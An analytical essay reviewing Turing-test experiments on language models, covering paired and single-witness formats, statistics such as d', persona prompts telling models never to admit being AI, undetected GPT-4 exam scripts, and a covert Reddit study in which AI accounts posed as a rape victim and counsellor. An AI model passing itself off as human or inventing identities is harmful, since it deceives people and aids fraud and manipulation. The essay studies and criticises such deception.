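The persona raised the model's success rate by more than 20 points in both tests, and the hard test lowered it by about as much. Rahimov and colleagues report chi-squared values for the difference between the tests that do not match their tables. They give 4.97 without the persona and 6.21 with it, but recomputing without a small-sample correction gives about 6.2 and 5.2. They may have assigned 6.21 to the wrong comparison. Both differences are significant at the 5% level either way, so the discrepancy does not affect their conclusion that judges were more accurate in the hard test.

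The reason is much harder to identify because the researchers changed the number of witnesses, the length of the chat, the quiz, the pay and the human's incentive all at once. They suggest that the side-by-side format was critical, but their data don't show its effect separately from those of the other changes.

The paired format would lower the rate even if the judges were no better at telling humans from machines. The easy test had no human witnesses, so its human success rate is unknown. If it was 67%, as in Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, d' for the model with the persona is z(67%) − z(56%), or about 0.29, which corresponds to a success rate of about 42% in a paired test. The observed 29% has a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 47%, so the format and chance could explain the whole drop. Without the persona, the same calculation predicts 26%, just outside the observed rate's interval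 of 2% to 22%. Something else probably helped the judges in that case, although a slightly higher human success rate would bring the prediction inside the interval.

The paper's conclusion also lists age among the factors that influenced judges' accuracy, but none of the researchers' tests for an effect of age came close to significance.

### A test without a time limit

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026; earlier version 2025) tried to follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible. They ran 37 games in which GPT-4 Turbo imitated a human, and 37 in which a man imitated a woman, the benchmark Turing had asked for.

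All the games took place at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The judge sat in a different room from the human witnesses, and everyone practised with the chat software first. The judge could question both witnesses for as long as they liked, then labelled one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN" with sticky notes. The researchers kept computer science and philosophy students out of the machine games because Turing had wanted judges who were not experts on machines.

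GPT-4 Turbo won one of 37 games (2.7%), while the men passed for women in 21 of 37 (57%), so GPT-4 Turbo fell far short of Turing's benchmark. One sentence in the results section swaps the two figures, but the abstract and the statistical analysis support the order given here.

The men's rate is surprising, since the women could simply tell the truth. With 37 games, the interval runs from 41% to 71%, so the true rate could be above or below 50%. If it is 57%, even a perfect imitator of humans would score lower, because it would win only half its games. A man can beat 50% the same way GPT-4.5's persona did, by fitting the judge's idea of a woman better than the actual woman does.

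Temtsin and colleagues suspect that the time limit explains why GPT-4 Turbo scored 3% when GPT-4.5 scored 73%. They suggest that five-minute limits may explain the passes in other experiments. Their own judges took about 14 minutes on average in the machine games and 24 minutes in the other games.

The evidence that longer games help judges is thin. The length of a game did not significantly predict whether the judge was right, although judges made only one mistake in the machine games, so there was little to predict. Judges were also right in all four games that ended within five minutes. Longer games have not helped judges in other experiments either. GPT-5 and LLaMA with the persona still scored above 50% in fifteen-minute games, and ChatGPT 5.2 scored 48% in the Finnish test, where games lasted at least half an hour.

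The prompt looks like a better explanation. It contained instructions for GPT-4 Turbo to "answer in formal language", use at most two sentences, and make frequent grammatical errors. Judges in several experiments have taken formality as a sign of a machine, and Jones and Bergen designed their persona to be as informal as possible. The prompt also included an instruction to pause before answering, but a language model can't control when its text appears. Unless the software added a delay, the speed of the replies could have exposed the machine in every game.

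The model matters as well. GPT-4o, a later model from the same family, scored 22% with a plain prompt in five-minute games, and ChatGPT-4 won only one of Restrepo Echavarría's ten games. An older model with an unsuitable prompt would probably have done badly under almost any rules.

Even so, 3% is lower than 22%, and the judges may account for some of that difference. Like Jones and Bergen's undergraduates, they shared a university with the human witnesses. They had also rehearsed and took part in person, which probably made them more attentive than people doing an online task for a flat fee. The researchers excluded five of the 42 machine games because of server faults or participants who misunderstood their roles. If GPT-4 Turbo had won all five, its rate would still have been only 14%.

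Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models, but the later scores of GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 make that doubtful. Running a recent model with an informal persona under their rules, or using their formal prompt in a five-minute game, would test this directly.

### Six tasks and two kinds of judge

How human a machine seems can also depend on the task. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared six tasks in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. Their preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, has the detailed results.

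Three of the tasks involved language: writing a caption for a picture, giving the first word that a cue brings to mind, and chatting by text. The other three involved vision: naming the main colour in a picture, naming three things in it, and producing a sequence of eye movements across it. Nearly all the judgements came from single-witness tests, in which the judge saw one answer or one finished conversation and could not ask questions. Half of the material came from humans.

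| Task | Machine success rate | Human success rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 54% | 67% | 0.34 |
| Word association | 53% | 58% | 0.13 |
| Conversation | 53% | 66% | 0.34 |
| Main colour | 39% | 55% | 0.40 |
| Objects in a picture | 37% | 53% | 0.41 |
| Eye movements | 50% | 63% | 0.33 |

Machines passed as human more often when writing captions (54%) than when choosing objects (37%), but judges were also less willing to call real people human in the object task. When d' is calculated here from the rates at which machines and people were judged human, it is almost the same for five of the six tasks, including these two, and corresponds to a success rate of about 40% in a paired test. The exception is word association, at about 46%, perhaps because a single word reveals so little.

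The eye-movement result reflects the judges' ability at least as much as the machines'. As a check, Zhang and colleagues laid the same eye movements over different pictures, and people were right only half the time. They were right 82% of the time when the eyes appeared to stay fixed on one random spot. Judges could recognise an absurd pattern but not one that belonged to another picture, so a machine did not have to be very accurate to fool them.

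These rates average over many models, some of them old. One newer model, GPT-4o, did all six tasks, and the judges' accuracy against it ranged from 44% to 56%. Zhang and colleagues describe its answers as largely indistinguishable from people's. But 44% accuracy, on the object task, means that judges called GPT-4o's answers human about 12 percentage points more often than they did people's answers. If that gap is reliable, the judges noticed a difference between the two but drew the wrong conclusion about which was human.

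The researchers also varied the judges. Judges' gender and education made no significant difference. People who came to the laboratory did about as well as online workers at judging captions and words, and slightly better at judging conversations. Thirty-three AI experts recognised more of the machines' answers than other people did, but were no better at recognising the humans' answers. Telling judges that exactly half the answers came from humans had no significant effect.

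Replacing human judges with software had a much larger effect. Most of the AI judges were simple classifiers trained on labelled examples. Machine captions passed as human 54% of the time with human judges and 17% with a classifier, and for eye movements the rates were 50% and 20%. People were better than the classifier only at the colour task. But the classifiers had an advantage from their training. When the researchers trained them on only the few examples that people had seen in a separate feedback experiment, people did better with captions too.

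A different judge can reverse the ranking of the machines. BlenderBot, an older chatbot from Meta, was the hardest model for people to recognise in conversation and the easiest for a classifier, which processed only one sentence at a time.

BlenderBot's rate also depended on its conversation partner. Judges called it human 67% of the time when it was talking to another AI, but 49% of the time when it was talking to a person. They called people talking to each other human 64% of the time. A strange remark may be easier to notice next to a normal human reply than next to another strange remark.

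The success rate changed most when Zhang and colleagues let judges ask the questions. In the phone app they built, a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then said which was which. The judges were right every time, so the model's success rate was zero, although ChatGPT-3.5 had been one of the more convincing machines in the recorded conversations.

The researchers offer several reasons. Judges in the live test could choose awkward topics, and the model sometimes refused to answer and said it was an AI. People typed on phones, so their replies differed from the model's in length and speed, even though the software delayed the model's messages. Judges were still always right when the researchers asked the human witnesses to imitate a machine.

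Another 188 games, played by 28 people, used a different model, Meta's Llama 3 70B, with its safeguards switched off. The score was no longer perfect, though people made fewer mistakes as the conversations grew longer. A live paired test is therefore harder for a machine than a recorded conversation, but how much harder depends on the machine.

### Imitating one particular person

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine has to pass for someone the judge knows, rather than for any human, as in all the experiments above. The judge chats with two witnesses, the real person (the target) and an impersonator, and must say which is the target. The success rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the impersonator.

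The researchers first ran the game with ten groups of three friends. All three chatted in one room for up to ten minutes about an invented problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The set topic and a ban on unrelated personal questions stopped judges from asking, for example, what they had given the target for their birthday. Players took turns in each role and won money for succeeding. The impersonators won 13 of 30 games (43%), so the friends were not clearly better than chance at recognising each other.

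Wellyanto and colleagues then built a machine to imitate the paper's lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and could search an archive of 434,085 messages that he and his correspondents had exchanged over about ten years. Its prompt included his personality test scores, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The judges were 20 of his friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years. The researchers did not tell them that a machine was involved.

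| Witnesses | Who imitates whom | Impersonator's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | One friend imitates another | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Machine and a friend | Both imitate the author | Machine chosen in 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Machine and the author | Machine imitates the author | 7 of 20 (35%) |

The machine's rate was 70% against friends who were pretending to be the author and 35% against the author himself. A rate of 50% against the friends would mean that the machine was as convincing as they were, while 50% against the author is what a perfect copy of him would score.

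The samples are tiny, and neither rate differs significantly from 50%. If the machine's true rate were the same against both opponents, a gap this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The two sets of games also differed in other ways. For example, the author was answering two judges at once, which may have made him a weaker opponent than usual.

The judges' comments suggest that the machine overdid its imitation. One friend complained about too many emojis, and another noticed that it wrote "let's gooooo" early in the chat, when the author usually saves it for the end. A judge who had never met the author could not have used the second clue. Wellyanto and colleagues mention a similar project, the Individual Turing Test, in which machines failed to convince people who knew the target but did far better with strangers.

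They warn that their rates are not comparable with those from tests that use strangers as judges. A rate of 35% here does not mean the machine seemed less human than GPT-4.5 did at 73%. When asked afterwards, only six of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI. A judge could easily believe both witnesses were human and still see that one was not the author.

### When can two rates be compared?

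We can learn almost nothing about OpenAI's models by comparing their success rates across experiments, because the test format, prompt, time limit, language and judges also changed. GPT-4 scored 54% in 2024, GPT-4.5 scored 73% in 2025, GPT-5 scored 59% in the fifteen-minute games, and ChatGPT 5.2 scored 48% in Finnish in May 2026. The decline since 2025 is therefore not good evidence that the models have become less human-like. GPT-4's score is not directly comparable with the others either, since it comes from a single-witness test and would be about 40% in a paired one.

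The cleanest solution is to test both models in the same experiment and assign judges to them at random, as Jones and Bergen did with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. To compare models across separate experiments, researchers have to keep the following the same:

- the question and the format, including whether judges can ask questions or only read
- the prompt, and any software that delays or shortens the model's messages
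- where the judges come from, how much they know about AI, what the researchers tell them and whether they earn anything for being right
- who the human witnesses are, what they have in common with the judges and how hard they have reason to try
- the time limit, the permitted topics and the grounds for excluding a game.

Giving every model the same prompt is not always fair, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. Researchers can instead run a preliminary experiment to choose the best prompt they can find for each model, but the comparison then depends partly on how hard they looked.

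A trend over several years is harder to establish, because the judges change even if researchers recruit them in the same way. People who have used chatbots every day since 2023 may notice things that nobody noticed then. One remedy is to include the same machine in every experiment. Suppose it scores 56% one year and 46% two years later, with the same prompt and rules. Unless the drop is luck, the judges or the human witnesses must have changed. A new model that scored 56% in the second experiment would then be more convincing than the old one, even though the old one also scored 56% in the first.

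ELIZA already serves as a reference to some extent, but judges recognise it too easily. A model that scores near 50% would be a more sensitive reference.

It should also be a model that anyone can download and keep, because companies withdraw older models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Nobody can repeat the Personal Imitation Game with the original machine, since Google has retired that version of Gemini and the researchers destroyed the message archive to protect the people in it.

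Finally, the difference between two rates is less certain than either rate alone. For independent experiments:

**standard error of the difference = √(first standard error² + second standard error²)**

With 250 independent games in each experiment and rates near 50%, each rate has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 4.5. Chance could therefore easily produce a gap of less than about 9 points, even if everything else had stayed the same.

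## Does the success rate measure a machine's power to deceive?

Jones and Bergen think it does. In the 2025 preprint on their paired test, they call the test an "exacting" measure of a model's ability to deceive people into believing it is a real person. In the 2026 journal version, they replaced "exacting" with "direct".

There is a fairly strong case that the success rate measures a machine's power to deceive. Each success means that a judge whose task was to identify the machine got it wrong. The judge knows that one witness is a machine, can ask almost anything, and can compare the machine with a real person. A machine that fools judges under these conditions could presumably fool people who aren't looking for it. Jones and Bergen therefore think that such models could help to spread misinformation or carry out social engineering (tricking people into handing over things like money or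 passwords).

A high success rate is a warning sign, but it is hard to estimate from the rate how many people a machine would deceive outside the experiment.

### Guesses and beliefs

Judges have to give a verdict even when they have no idea who is human, so a wrong verdict may just be an unlucky guess. Suppose two machines each get 50 "human" verdicts from 100 judges in a single-witness test. The first machine never replies, so the judges guess at random. The second talks so well that 50 judges are certain they met a person, and the other 50 recognise it as a machine. Both have a 50% success rate, but only the second deceived anyone. Jones and Bergen mentioned the silent witness in 2023 as a weakness of the 50% baseline.

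Confidence ratings help to separate guesses from beliefs. In the paired test, judges moved a slider whose middle meant "total guess" and whose ends meant complete confidence in one witness or the other. One judge, who seems to have held a false belief, was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 was the human and wrote that the real person had "human imitation vibes". In the 2024 single-witness test, judges who took GPT-4 for a human were 73% confident on average, which Jones and Bergen cite as evidence that these judges were not guessing at random.

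But we can't tell from the average how many people were deceived. It could be 73% because everyone was fairly sure, or because 73 judges in 100 were certain and the other 27 had no idea. A more useful figure would be the share of all judges who were both wrong and, say, at least 80% confident. Even this would only be a rough guide to behaviour, because judges risk nothing by moving a slider. Someone who is 80% confident that a stranger online is a real person might still refuse to lend them money.

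The paired format can also understate a machine's power to deceive. A judge who finds both witnesses believable still has to label one a machine. If the real person is slightly more convincing, the machine loses, although it might have deceived the same judge in an ordinary chat. People online seldom compare a suspicious account with someone they know is human, so a single-witness test is closer to their situation.

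### People who are not looking for a machine

Judges in a Turing test have been warned about the machine, and their only job is to find it. Jones and Bergen wrote in 2024 that their results probably set a lower bound on deception in everyday settings, where people may not be on their guard. They also expect the worst harms where people don't know they are dealing with an AI. The small study in Ramos's review is consistent with the lower-bound claim, since people did much better after a warning.

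Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much a lack of suspicion could matter. Judges in the 2024 experiment said "human" to 67% of humans and 54% of GPT-4 witnesses, which gives a d' of 0.34. Suppose the same people are chatting online without a thought of AI, and accept 99% of real people as human. If their sensitivity stays the same, the calculation for GPT-4 is:

**z(99%) − 0.34 = 2.33 − 0.34 = 1.99**

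About 98% of the bell curve lies below 1.99, so these people would accept GPT-4 as human about 98% of the time, though the only change would be that they had stopped being suspicious.

Still, the test result is not a lower bound for every kind of deception. A judge in a five-minute game can't phone the witness, look up an old photograph or ask a friend for advice. A fraudster also eventually has to ask for money, which may make the victim suspicious, while the machine in the test doesn't have to ask for anything. Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more would better show how well a model could sustain a long deception. Their 54% is more plausible as a lower bound for brief, casual contact than for a romance scam that lasts months.

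### What a model can do and what it would do unasked

GPT-4.5 reached a 73% success rate with a persona prompt that also told it never to say anything suggesting that it was an AI. Its success rate is therefore evidence that it can pass as human when instructed to, but not that it would pretend to be human without being told. Jones and Bergen expect that a language model without any prompt would fail the test for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI.

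Researchers would need a different experiment to find out whether a model would pretend to be a person without being told to. They could give it an ordinary task in which passing for a person would help, such as persuading a busy shop to hold an item, with instructions that don't mention its identity. The people it contacts could then sincerely ask whether they are talking to a person, and researchers could measure the share of conversations in which the model says yes. A model with a 73% success rate in a Turing test could still have a rate of zero in this experiment.

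The first experiment, which measures ability, is more useful for assessing the risk of fraud, because the fraudster will supply the prompt. Assessing whether a model might mislead people on its own initiative requires the second experiment.

A low success rate isn't strong evidence that a model can't deceive people, either. GPT-4.5 scored only 36% without the persona, and a fraudster can keep trying prompts until one works. In 2023, Jones and Bergen thought that much better prompts than theirs very likely existed, and that their results therefore underestimated GPT-4.

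### Exam answers from students who did not exist

The most direct way to study people who have not been warned about machine output is to give it to them during their normal work. Scarfe and colleagues did this at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023, as reported in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024). They set up accounts for 33 fictitious psychology students and submitted 63 exam scripts written by GPT-4, to be marked alongside 1,134 from real students. The markers did not know about the experiment.

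Students took the exams online at home. Some exams required short answers of up to 200 words and others a 1,500-word essay. Scarfe and colleagues used a simple prompt to ask GPT-4 for an answer with references, and submitted the text almost unchanged. They didn't tell the model to sound like a student.

University rules prohibited AI, and the standard guidance for markers on spotting misconduct was to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, material from outside the course and references that did not support the claims. Markers flagged only four of the 63 AI scripts for any kind of poor practice or misconduct, so 94% went undetected. They mentioned AI in only two of those flags. If only those two count as detections, 97% went undetected. All four were short-answer exams, and markers flagged none of the 17 essays.

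The 94% is correct, but we can't compare it with 50%, because nobody asked the markers to label each script "human" or "AI". They graded the scripts and raised a concern only if something bothered them. As in a single-witness test, the baseline is the rate for humans, which here is the share of honest scripts that go unflagged. That share is probably close to 100%.

To interpret the 94%, we need to know how often markers flag real scripts as well. Scarfe and colleagues report the flag rate only for the AI scripts. The table shows what three hypothetical rates for real scripts would imply about the markers' ability to tell the two apart.

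| Honest scripts flagged | AI scripts flagged | d' | Estimated accuracy in a paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 6.3% | 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 6.3% | 0.80 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 6.3% | 1.56 | 87% |

In both the first and last rows, 94% of AI scripts go undetected. In the first, the flags don't help distinguish AI scripts from honest ones. In the last, the markers are quite good at telling them apart but very reluctant to accuse anyone.

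The real scripts from these exams couldn't provide a purely human comparison anyway, because some students had probably used AI too. Scarfe and colleagues say they cannot estimate how many. Scripts written before ChatGPT's release or in supervised exams would be better.

A missing flag also doesn't prove that the marker believed a student wrote the script. The marker may have suspected AI but lacked proof, or the time to pursue it. Scarfe and colleagues describe the scripts as "virtually undetectable", but their evidence shows only that busy markers following that university's procedures flagged almost none of them. The experts recruited by Russell and colleagues caught 93% of AI articles when detection was their task.

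For a student thinking of cheating, though, the 94% is the relevant figure, because it estimates the chance of going undetected. With only 63 scripts, the 95% interval is about 85% to 98%. Scarfe and colleagues think the real chance was higher, because a careful cheat would edit the text. Students also had an incentive to cheat, since the AI scripts earned higher grades on average than the real ones.

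### AI comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView without telling users or moderators. OpenAI used the same forum for its persuasion percentiles. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments, from 33 accounts, in *How Far Did They Go?*. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose the best, and the software posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on guesses about the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

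The researchers measured persuasion. Users of the forum can give an award to a comment that changes their mind. The draft results suggested that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

The researchers did not measure how often users took the accounts for people. According to their draft, users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated, but nobody had asked them, and someone who suspected an AI could have scrolled on. Their silence is weaker evidence than the 94% from the exam study, where the markers at least had a duty to report concerns. The experiment also can't show how much the disguise contributed to the persuasion, because the researchers did not post comparable comments labelled as AI-generated.

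Jaidka and Ahmed found that the comments appealed to authority more often than human counter-arguments on the forum, were more adversarial, and relied more on outside sources than on experience. Even so, 43% of them contained a first-person claim to some identity, such as a profession or a personal history. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reader who believed such a comment was deceived about the writer's identity or history as well as about whether the writer was human. A Turing test success rate doesn't measure that additional deception.

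The moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended, and told the community in April 2025. They objected that the researchers had manipulated people without consent and broken the forum's rule against AI comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that the topic was important enough to justify it, and that they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots.

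The approval process also drew objections. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, the ethics board had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers moved to personalised replies without asking it again. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended the project, saying it yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. It later told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action.

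Scarfe and colleagues didn't get their markers' consent either. But senior university staff had approved the study, paid markers covered the extra work, and the researchers later explained everything to the markers, who were supportive. The markers were also doing their usual job, whereas the Reddit users had come to discuss their own opinions, and some received invented stories of sexual assault in reply.

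A machine that avoids suspicion may not have much influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot. For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views of universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted other people's by 0.36. Everyone knew they were using a chatbot, so the experiment tested the effect of hiding its motive rather than its identity. A machine posing as a person could face a similar trade-off, because arguing harder would give people more reason to question whether they were talking to a person.

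### The same success rate at different base rates

The risk to someone online also depends on the base rate, the share of their conversation partners that are machines. Suppose a person talks to 1,000 partners, 100 of them machines, and judges them as accurately as the judges in the 2024 experiment judged GPT-4 and humans.

- Of the 100 machines, the person calls 54 human and 46 machines.
- Of the 900 humans, the person calls 603 human and 297 machines.

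The person said "machine" 343 times and was right 46 times, or about 13% of the time. Each partner had a 10% chance of being a machine before the conversation, so the verdict added very little information. Overall, the person judged 649 partners correctly. Someone who answered "human" every time would have judged 900 correctly but identified no machines.

If b is the base rate, s the machine's success rate and h the human success rate, then:

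**chance that a "machine" verdict is right = b(1 − s) ÷ [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − h)]**

**chance that a "human" verdict is wrong = bs ÷ [bs + (1 − b)h]**

The next table keeps s at 54% and h at 67%, and changes only the base rate.

| Partners that are machines | "Machine" verdicts that are right | "Human" verdicts that are wrong | Machines taken for human, per 1,000 partners | Humans taken for machines, per 1,000 partners |
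|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 5 | 327 |
| 10% | 13% | 8% | 54 | 297 |
| 50% | 58% | 45% | 270 | 165 |
| 90% | 93% | 88% | 486 | 33 |

The machine's success rate is 54% in every row, but the effects of the person's judgements depend on how common machines are. When machines are rare, the main harm is that the person wrongly dismisses hundreds of real people. When machines are common, almost everything the person accepts as human is a machine.

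In practice, someone who met one machine in every 100 partners would not keep the same cut-off and would soon stop accusing a third of the humans. If they relaxed it until they accepted 99% of real people, they would also accept a machine like GPT-4 about 98% of the time, by the earlier calculation. Each machine can therefore be more likely to deceive the people it meets when machines are rare, even though machines deceive fewer people in total.

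The same arithmetic applies to exams. Suppose markers flag 6.3% of AI scripts and 1% of honest ones. If 5% of the scripts come from AI, only about a quarter of the flags will be right, but if half come from AI, about 86% will be right. A university deciding how to treat a flagged student therefore needs an estimate of how many students cheat as well as the detection rate.

The number of attempts can matter more to the total harm than the success rate. A machine with a success rate of 10% that contacts a million people will deceive 100,000 of them, while one with a rate of 73% that contacts 1,000 people will deceive 730.
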